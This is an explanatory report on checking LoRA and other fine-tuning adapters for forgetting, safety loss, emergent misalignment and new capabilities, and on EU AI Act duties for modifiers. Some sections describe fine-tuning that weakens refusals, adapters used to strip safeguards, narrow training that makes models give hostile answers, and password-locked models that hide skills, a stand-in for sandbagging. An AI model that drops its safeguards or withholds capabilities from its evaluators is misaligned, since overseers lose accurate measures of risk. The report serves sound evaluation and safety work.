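PiSSA scored 3.5 points higher than LoRA on HumanEval+ and about a point lower on MBPP+, so the two are close on coding. But general-text loss rose four times as much with PiSSA. Choosing between them on HumanEval+ alone would favour PiSSA and miss this larger change.

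A rise of 0.011 in general-text loss means the model, on average, gives the correct next token about 1.1% less probability than before. For PiSSA, the drop is about 4.2%. These are small changes, and the experiment doesn't show which abilities, if any, a user would miss. General-text loss is useful because it detects changes too small for most benchmarks to detect.

The learning rate can matter more than the method. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, a rank-7 LoRA with a learning rate of 0.001 scored 83.1% on GSM8K, and a rank-14 LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001 scored 83.2%. Despite these similar scores, the loss on general text rose by 0.024 in the rank-7 run and by only 0.002 in the rank-14 run. They had chosen both rates by task accuracy alone, as most people who train models do. When several settings score about the same on the task, it makes sense to choose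 the one that raises general-text loss least.

Over twelve settings, four of which used an image generator instead of a language model, LoRA forgot least in nine. PiSSA never did.

### Why another benchmark favours orthogonal fine-tuning

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics or medicine and measured forgetting with tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and general reasoning. Full fine-tuning of Qwen on mathematics raised its mathematics score from 35.3% to 50.6% but lowered its general score from 47.0% to 34.2%. A rank-8 LoRA scored 42.5% in mathematics and 39.2% on the general tests. OFT with a similar number of parameters did better on both, scoring 46.9% and 44.4%.

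The most likely reason for the disagreement is the learning rate. Li and colleagues point out that PEFT-Arena used one learning rate for all methods in its supervised training, and trained each configuration only once. In their own mathematics tests on Qwen, they selected a rate for LoRA that was three to thirty times lower than the rate for OFT at two of three adapter sizes. A shared rate that suits OFT could easily be too high for LoRA, and high rates make LoRA forget more.

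Some of the PEFT-Arena results look like failed training. For example, PiSSA lowered the Llama model's mathematics score from about 28% to under 1%. Chance may also have affected the results, since the Qwen model's general score fell by 7.8 points with a rank-8 LoRA, 12.1 at rank 16 and 8.8 at rank 32, with no obvious reason for the larger drop at rank 16.

The two experiments also measured different things. Huang and colleagues trained on more data (50,000 mathematics examples) and scored written answers, with a context of only 1,024 tokens for the general tests. A model that had learned to write long solutions might have run out of room, and its lower score would look like forgetting. Li and colleagues did find two language settings where OFT caused less forgetting than LoRA, both in mathematics, with the largest adapters on Llama and the smallest on Qwen.

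The experiment with tuned learning rates and repeated runs is the better guide for ranking the methods, and it gives no general reason to prefer OFT. But PEFT-Arena shows the risk of taking a learning rate from somebody else's recipe. Its rank-8 LoRA gained 7 points in mathematics and lost nearly 8 on everything else.

Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised training. On the same Qwen model, Huang and colleagues found that training LoRA this way on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 11.6 points and the general score by 1.3. After training on medicine, the general score fell by 4.2 points, compared with 10.9 after supervised training. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which are always close to what it would have written without the training.

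Huang and colleagues also found that supervised training often goes past the best balance between learning and forgetting. With LoRA, the trainer can move partway back toward the base model without retraining by multiplying the trained correction by a number between 0 (the base model) and 1 (the full adapter). Testing a few values on both the trained task and general text takes little effort.

None of these comparisons included a prefix. The closest evidence is from the trained caches for long documents, where the prefix form did better than LoRA on unrelated tasks.

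### Refusals after harmless training

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can weaken this even if nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular collections of harmless instructions. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Both models gave more harmful answers than before, though the effect was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

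Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The model may forget its safety training as it forgets other things it learned, or training it to be as helpful as possible may conflict with its training to refuse. Their main tests on Llama used full fine-tuning, so the results are only indirect evidence about adapters. People can also use adapters to remove a model's safeguards deliberately, which is a reason to run safety tests on any adapter from an unknown source.

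Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested LoRA directly and found more mixed results. They trained four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets: general instructions, school mathematics, science problems with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each model and dataset, they tried two ranks and two choices of which matrices to adapt, and tested the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 400 trained versions. They gave each version 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections and used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the answers.

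Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before training. The two 8-billion-parameter models were back near their starting points, and Qwen3-4B, which started out unusually harmful, had improved. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers. If the pattern holds elsewhere, stopping after one or two passes may leave a model at its most harmful.

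The next table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful. For each dataset with checkable answers, the table uses the version with the best task accuracy, which is the one a trainer would most likely keep.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
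| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The alarming numbers for the Qwen models after multiple-choice training are mostly due to measurement error. These models had learned to answer with a single letter and often did so whatever the question was. When asked for help with something dangerous, a model might reply "C". Such replies are harmless, but Llama Guard marked many of them as unsafe, probably because it had seen nothing like them in its own training. The low figure for Qwen3-4B after yes-or-no training may also be unreliable, since that training led to one-word replies.

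Even when the answers made sense, the measured change in safety depended on which requests and which judge Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one collection of requests and less safe on another. A second judge, which checked only whether the model had complied with the request, usually gave higher figures than Llama Guard, because a model can respond to a dangerous request without refusing or giving harmful details. For the smallest model, the results from one judge sometimes showed safety improving while those from the other showed it getting worse.

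They also tested SafeLoRA, which corrects a trained adapter when its changes stray too far from the direction of the model's original safety training. It made the Llama models safer but less accurate. But with Qwen3-8B trained on science problems, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for plain LoRA. Adapters made with a method designed to preserve safety therefore need the same tests as any others.

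### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can also pick up bad behaviour far outside the subject of its training, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the original experiment, Betley and co-authors trained models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with code that contained security holes, which the examples never mentioned. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave hostile or misogynistic answers to questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rank-32 LoRA.

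In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied rank-1 adapters trained on bad medical advice. A rank-1 adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to each adapted matrix's output. Even so small an adapter can change a model's general conduct, which is a strong reason not to judge an adapter's risk by its size.

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. They asked eight open questions, none about code, and collected 800 answers from each trained model. Another model scored the answers, and they counted only those that were coherent and clearly misaligned. The rate of such answers was 3.4% with a low-rank LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

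Their explanation is that, with few trainable directions, a general shift towards bad behaviour may be the easiest way to lower the training loss. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to fit the insecure code without that shift, so the shift wouldn't lower the loss further. But limited capacity can't be the full explanation, because full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice still led to broad misalignment in about 22% of answers. Drake and Eberstadt think it also matters how close the training data are to the bad behaviour the model already represents.

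The comparison covers one family of models, some results come from a single seed, and each method had one fixed learning rate. It still usefully qualifies the research on forgetting. LoRA usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning does, but on this dataset it spread bad behaviour further.

### Which checks to run

All of these checks compare the adapted model with its base model, using the same prompts and settings. If the adapter is unmerged, the tester can switch it off and repeat the run.

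1. **Measure the loss on ordinary text** unrelated to the training data. This is quick, and it helps in choosing between settings with similar task scores.
2. **Test the abilities that users still need.** A model that only sorts support tickets can afford to get worse at history. A general assistant can't, and it should at least have a test of instruction following, some factual questions and some reasoning problems.
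3. **Send harmful requests from at least two collections**, and have one judge look for harmful content and another for refusals. Add some harmless requests that sound dangerous, to see whether the model now refuses too much.
4. **Ask open questions about unrelated subjects**, several times each. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used 240 prompts with four answers to each. Variety matters because, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports, the misalignment is uneven across questions. Repetition matters because the rates can be low: at 3.4%, someone who reads twenty answers has about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.
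5. **Read a sample of the answers**, and measure how coherent they are. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did this with perplexity, which is high when another language model finds the text improbable, and they recommend reporting it next to every safety score.

Several kinds of bad result have innocent explanations:

| Warning sign | Possible false alarm | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Many more "unsafe" answers after training on short replies | The replies are single letters or nonsense | Read them, check perplexity, and put the safety questions in the trained format |
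| A lower score on general tests | The length limit cuts answers off, or the scoring software can't find the answer in the new format | Raise the limit, read the failures, and compare the loss on general text |
| Fewer refusals | The model now explains the risks without giving harmful details | Use a judge that looks for harmful content |
| A change on only one safety collection | That collection's choice of requests | Try another collection |
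| More misalignment than in published results | A different prompt format or way of counting | Test the base model in exactly the same way |

The last kind of false alarm can be large. Drake and Eberstadt found that 4.8% of answers were misaligned with a plain prompt format and 2.1% with the model's own chat format. When they repeated the original Qwen experiment, counting only coherent answers raised the misalignment rate from 4.8% to 6.6%.

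Incoherent answers can also hide harmful behaviour. A model that answers every safety question with "C" may pass a judge that checks only for compliance, then give harmful advice when a user's question happens to fit the format it was trained on. Testing the safety of such a model therefore requires safety questions in that format.

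## Judging whether an adapter adds a capability or brings one out

All these checks take time, and there is a tempting argument for skipping the ones that measure capabilities:

1. The base model's weights are frozen.
2. An adapter has few parameters, so it can hold little information.
3. An adapter can therefore only bring out what the base model could already do.
4. The base model's developer has already evaluated what it could do.

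The argument that an adapted model needs no new capability tests relies on some false assumptions. Behaviour can change even when the original weights are frozen, very little information can switch on a large skill, and an evaluation covers only what its testers managed to bring out. The argument's claim that adapters only bring out existing abilities is partly true, and is the one researchers have argued about most. Even if the whole argument were true, the model would still need safety tests, because the argument doesn't cover propensities.

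### Frozen weights

Freezing the original weights during training doesn't restrict what the finished model computes. A merged LoRA model is a model with different weights, and someone who receives only the merged file can't tell that the original matrices were frozen. The unmerged version computes the same function, apart from rounding.

The argument would also prove too much. Let $W_F$ be a weight matrix after full fine-tuning. It is always possible to write

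$$W_F=W+(W_F-W)$$

and to call $W$ the frozen part and the difference an adapter. If a frozen $W$ made new tests unnecessary, full fine-tuning would never require them either.

The idea that an adapter brings out a capability the model already has is more plausible for a prefix than for LoRA, because a prefix leaves the weight matrices the model uses unchanged. Genewein and colleagues argue that a prefix can't teach a substantially new task.

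### Small adapters and large skills

An adapter can hold a lot of information. Tan and colleagues estimate a rank-16 LoRA at 10 megabytes, enough to hold the text of several long novels.

An adapter that holds very little information can still change what a model does, because one bit is enough to choose between two things the model can already do. If a model can solve problems by working through them but usually answers immediately, a slight push towards working through them could raise its score on every mathematics test.

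Kang, Shi and Chen (2025), in *Model Whisper*, came close to isolating this effect. They placed 20 vectors before the input of a frozen model and trained them on the test questions, without the answers, to make the model more certain of each next token. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 74.4%. The vectors can't have taught the model any mathematics from outside, because nothing in the training indicated which answers were right. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same method changed the score from 50.6% to 49.4%, so that model apparently had no similar ability to bring out.

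Part of the Qwen gain probably comes from a low baseline. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured 64.5% for the same untrained model when they accepted any correct answer in a box, wherever it stood in the text. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with answers that software can check.)

The same interpretation applies to the adapters with 13 trained numbers. When training so few numbers produces a large gain, most of the skill must have been in the base model already. This supports the view that adapters elicit existing skills, but it is also evidence against relying on old test results alone, because the base model's ordinary score did not reveal a skill that almost anyone could have brought out.

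### New facts

LoRA can teach a model a fact it has never seen, so adapters can do more than bring out what was already there. The secret codes that Tan and colleagues' adapter memorised were random, so the base model couldn't have contained them.

Ordinary facts are harder to add without side effects. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on varying numbers of facts it didn't know. The model learned new facts, and training worked best when the data mixed them with facts it already knew. But its scores on other question-answering tests fell, and it became more confident and seldom declined to answer. A LoRA can therefore add knowledge while making the model less reliable on other questions.

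Some researchers take the opposite view. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rank Structured Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, cite a 2025 paper by Liu and co-authors for the finding that training with added parameters mainly activates existing capabilities instead of introducing new knowledge. They restate this as a formula, in which the adapted layer's output is the old output plus a correction:

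$$h=Wx+\Delta W\,x$$

The formula puts no limit on what $\Delta W$ contains, and it holds for full fine-tuning too, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the correction only strengthens or weakens what the model already represents. "Mainly activates" may well describe typical adapters, since most people train them on tasks the base model can already partly do. But it doesn't limit what an adapter can do, so someone who trains a LoRA on confidential engineering documents should assume that the model now contains some of the information in them.

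### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Skills are harder to judge than facts, because a model may have a skill and rarely use it. The best-known attempt to settle the matter is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem. The measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then for that problem

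$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Across mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
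|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled a model's reliability, but the range of problems it could solve at all got smaller. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones.

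The results were quite different for *distillation*, which is supervised training on solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model however many attempts each had. This matters for adapters because people train many LoRAs on answers from experts or stronger models, and for those even the leading sceptical paper's results suggest new capabilities.

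One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

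Lucky guesses can't fully explain what Yue and colleagues saw, though. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and for 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

Chen and colleagues make the more damaging objection that a falling total of solvable problems can hide real gains. They followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

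The formula for pass@k explains why ordinary training tends to cause such losses. Trainers usually sample about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, $p$ is probably around 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it makes the model produce its most common solutions even more often. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests.

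Some problems may appear newly solved by chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chance is much less likely to explain the second experiment, where the total rose.

### Skills the base model didn't show

The clearest evidence for new skills comes from tasks that pretraining hardly covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models, so they knew what the models had seen. The pretraining data consisted of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised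 it on those problems and on ones of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

Reinforcement learning still depended on what the base model had seen in pretraining. It could carry the skill over to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when simple examples from that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when the data included little or nothing from it.

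In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with a newly invented syntax. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Plain reinforcement learning failed because no answer earned a reward. So they first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved every puzzle. It would be odd to call this elicitation, since no plausible amount of sampling from the original model would have revealed the skill.

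Other tasks show less improvement. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, found that after reinforcement learning, accuracy was near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. By contrast, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that models that read images gained new spatial skills in a range where the base model had effectively no valid solutions.

A model may know all the steps of a task but be unable to combine them, a case that falls between eliciting a skill and adding one. Qu (2026) studied this case in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each. After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved nothing,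 while Gemma-3-1B averaged 47.6% on a single attempt.

The reason was in Gemma's training records. Before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain two subproblems to chains of three to five, but achieved nothing when the model had seen no chains. That paper notes a tension with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills. Qu's results suggest that the difference may depend on whether the model ever happens to produce a complete solution during training.

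On familiar tasks, short training still mostly brings out abilities the model already has. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In another small model, training mostly strengthened internal features connected with layout, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around an answer. When answers had to be in a particular format, adding those features to the untrained model by hand raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like a modest improvement in reasoning.

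So it isn't always true that adapters only bring out existing abilities, but it's a good first guess for a short run of reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Most of this research isn't specifically about adapters, but LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the findings about elicitation probably carry over. It's less certain that a small adapter could learn something like the robot puzzles.

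### What the base model's evaluation covered

Even if an adapter only brings out a skill the model already had, the earlier evaluation covers that skill only if the testers brought it out too. Usually nobody can check whether they did, because nobody knows what the model can really do.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden skill a tester would recover without it.

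Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill completely. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even ones with a different password. Reinforcement learning often recovered the skill too when there were no demonstrations, only a way to score answers. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which could be unavailable if a model was more skilled than the people testing it.

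This result is a reason to include a lightly trained adapter in the base model's own evaluation, since the adapter may reveal skills that prompts miss. It also means that someone with a few good examples could unlock a hidden skill without knowing it was there. In *The Elicitation Game*, where the models' skills were locked in a way that was harder to undo, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden skill on a programming task.

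These locks are artificial, and the training that installed them may have left the skill easy to bring out. A skill that a model doesn't normally use, or strategically withholds, might be easier or harder to bring out.

A developer could instead leave a safety margin for whatever later training might bring out. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a unit for this in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. If $S(C)$ is the score of a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and an improvement after training raises the score to $S^*$, the *compute-equivalent gain* is the number $G$ for which

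$$S(G\cdot C)=S^*$$

A gain of 5 means the developer would have needed five times as much training computation to get the same score without the technique. Most of the techniques reviewed, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning on generated data, had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and a few were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

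These figures are dated because they come from models of 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues estimated them from published results without running experiments. Developers have since built many of the techniques into their models, so the remaining gain could be smaller, though it could be larger for techniques nobody had thought of then. The unit is still useful for planning a margin, but we can't use it to tell whether a gain was elicited or new, because both kinds raise the score.

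### The many-samples test

A tester can find out whether an adapter added a capability or brought one out by giving the base model every reasonable advantage and seeing whether the adapter's gain disappears.

1. **Choose problems** that weren't in the adapter's training data and that a model can't solve by guessing. With four answer options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.
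2. **Prompt the base model well**, as for any fair comparison, and include worked examples. Yue and colleagues left them out, which if anything made their base models look weaker.
3. **Sample many answers** to each problem from both models, with the same length limit and tools.
4. **Calculate success rates for each problem separately**, and read some of the base model's successful answers to see whether the reasoning holds up.

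If a model gets $c$ answers right out of $n$, the usual estimate of its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Using all $n$ answers gives a steadier estimate than generating only $k$ and checking whether any is right.

Suppose the base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. Over 64 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is $1-0.95^{64}$, or 96%. If an adapter raises the success rate on one attempt to 60%, it may well be eliciting a capability rather than adding one, because the base model could already produce the solution.

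The 5% has to be the success rate on each problem. An average of 5% over a hundred problems could also mean that the base model always solves five of them and never solves the rest. In that case, it would still solve only five with 64 attempts at each problem, and a rise to 60% would mean that the adapted model solves at least 55 problems the base model never did.

Suppose the base model fails a problem 1,000 times in a row and the adapted model solves it in 60% of attempts. This suggests that the adapter added a capability, but doesn't prove it. A thousand failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.1%, a model has a 37% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts, yet a training run that samples 320,000 answers to similar problems would produce about 320 correct ones. Gemma's 9,600 failures in Qu's experiment are a reason for caution. The tester should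 compare the number of samples in the test with the number used in training, and also test the base model on some of the training problems if they are available.

When the base model never succeeds, Qu suggests giving it the first few steps of a correct solution. If it can then finish, it had trouble putting the steps together. Testing each step separately also helps, though some of Qu's models failed an operation in isolation but used it correctly in a complete solution.

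| Base model with good prompts | Adapted model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About as good on one attempt | No clear lead | The adapter does the work of a prompt |
| Solves most problems, but only with many attempts | Solves the same problems reliably | Elicitation |
| Never succeeds alone, but can finish a solution someone else started | Solves many problems | The adapter taught it to combine skills it had |
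| Never succeeds, and fails on single steps or lacks the facts | Solves many problems | A new capability |

The test works best where software can check the answers. For a task such as planning a laboratory procedure, an expert might have to read hundreds of answers from the base model, and reading fewer would leave more doubt.

### Why reliability matters for risk

The risk of misuse often depends more on how reliably a model shows a skill than on where the skill came from. A base model that gives correct instructions 5% of the time is of little use to someone who can't tell which instructions are correct. An adapter that raises the rate to 60% makes the model far more useful to that person, even if it adds no new capability.

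An adapter adds less to what users can achieve when they can easily check each attempt. A program meant to break into a test server either works or doesn't, so a patient attacker could already generate and test 64 attempts with the base model. The adapter saves that attacker time.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole job in 11% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes the job in 82%. An adapter that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore take an agent from failing most attempts to completing most of them.

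Whether an adapter added a skill or brought it out matters most to the developer of the base model. If the adapter added the skill from specialised data, the danger comes mainly from that adapter and from people who have similar data. If a handful of ordinary examples brought the skill out, anyone who can fine-tune the base model can do the same, and the developer should revise the base model's evaluation.

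## Finding out whether rules or company policies require re-evaluation

Under EU law, a firm that trains an ordinary LoRA on someone else's general-purpose model almost never has to evaluate the result as a new model. The main exception is high-risk use, such as sorting job applications, where even a tiny adapter can require a new assessment. The model's original developer has wider duties. Company policies and US state laws also apply mainly to developers.

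### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, the company or person that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. All providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, and most must also document the model. Providers of the most advanced models, which are classed as having *systemic risk*, must also evaluate them for serious dangers and reduce those dangers. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is in this class.

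The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much training computation as the original model.

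A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$.

The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* and a note by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran give a figure ten times lower for the second case, about $3\times10^{21}$. That number comes from the draft guidelines, which counted a model as general-purpose from $10^{22}$ operations. The Commission raised this threshold to $10^{23}$ in the final text after deciding that some small research models among its reference examples were unrepresentative.

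The fixed thresholds are normally stricter than the real ratio, because most models in each category took more computation than the minimum for that category. A modifier who is near the limit should therefore try to find out how much computation the original model took.

### A worked example

Consider a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's annex gives a common approximation for training computation, which is six operations per parameter per token:

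$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=7.2\times10^{23}$$

LoRA needs about two thirds as much, or roughly four operations per parameter per token. A LoRA run on 100 million tokens therefore takes about

$$4\times(8\times10^{9})\times10^{8}=3.2\times10^{18}$$

operations. The threshold is a third of the original figure, or $2.4\times10^{23}$, which is 75,000 times more. To reach it, the LoRA run would have to process 7.5 trillion tokens, half as many as the model saw in its original training. The same proportion holds for a model of any size, since the number of parameters cancels out.

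If the modifier didn't know the original figure, the fixed threshold would still be about 10,000 times what this run used. The threshold in the outdated draft would be about 1,000 times what the run used, so the disagreement between the summaries doesn't matter for an ordinary LoRA.

Reinforcement learning takes more computation. If the model samples 320,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, sampling and training together take about $3\times10^{19}$ operations, and the threshold is still nearly 8,000 times higher. The Commission expects few current modifications to meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

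### What crossing the threshold would require

A modifier who crosses the threshold takes on duties only for the modification. For most general-purpose models, the modifier must document the change, including how they tested it, and account for the new training data. They must assess serious risks only if the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full evaluation duties.

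The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A firm with a typical adapter can reasonably rely on that. However, the criterion is still whether the model has changed significantly, and the Commission reserves the right to look at individual cases.

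### Further training by the original provider

The one-third test applies only to downstream modifiers. When the original provider trains its own model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computation the training took. It considers the large pretraining run the start of the model's lifecycle, and everything the provider later does to the model part of that lifecycle. The Commission's reason is that developers constantly merge weights, compress models and train one model on another's output, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the draft would have let a provider's own modification create a new model.

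If a new version counts as the same model, the provider's existing duties still apply to it, so the provider isn't excused from testing. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use.

Hosted fine-tuning falls between the two cases. Many developers train an adapter on examples that a customer uploads and keep it on their own servers. According to the Commission, who counts as the modifier depends on the circumstances, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer controls them, the customer's adapter could count as part of the developer's model. If the customer trained the same LoRA on a downloaded model, it would be the customer's own modification.

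### What a compute test misses

The compute test is useful because a modifier can apply it before training starts, with one line of arithmetic, whereas a test based on behaviour would itself require an evaluation. The test also treats large and small models alike because it uses a ratio, and training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more computation.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That division of work is sensible if the provider actually tests how its model behaves after light fine-tuning, since one such test can cover thousands of similar adapters.

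Training compute is a poor measure of how much an adapter changes a model. A rank-1 LoRA trained on bad medical advice can change a model's general behavior, and a short training run on a few good examples can bring out a hidden skill. Both use at least tens of thousands of times less compute than the compute threshold.

The division of work also fails for smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example was trained with less than a tenth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates it as a special case, its original provider has no duty to test for serious risks. Someone who trains a LoRA on it has no such duty either, even if the training data are dangerous.

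### A hybrid test

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes keeping the compute threshold and adding a check on likely consequences. It also considers treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests show otherwise. That would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many firms that adapt models couldn't do the testing.

Under their proposal, a modifier who uses more than a third of the original computation becomes a provider, as in the Commission's test. A modifier who uses less must do a *consequence scan*, a structured review of what could go wrong given the training data and the intended use, and becomes a provider if the scan finds major new risks. Training on well-kept industrial records would normally pass. Training on hate speech, even briefly, or changing the weights to remove a model's refusals would fail.

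The duties would depend on the kind of risk. A significant increase in ordinary risks, such as false accusations against real people, would trigger the documentation duties. Only a change in systemic risk would also trigger the full evaluation duties. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a substantial change unless tests showed that the model's risks had stayed the same.

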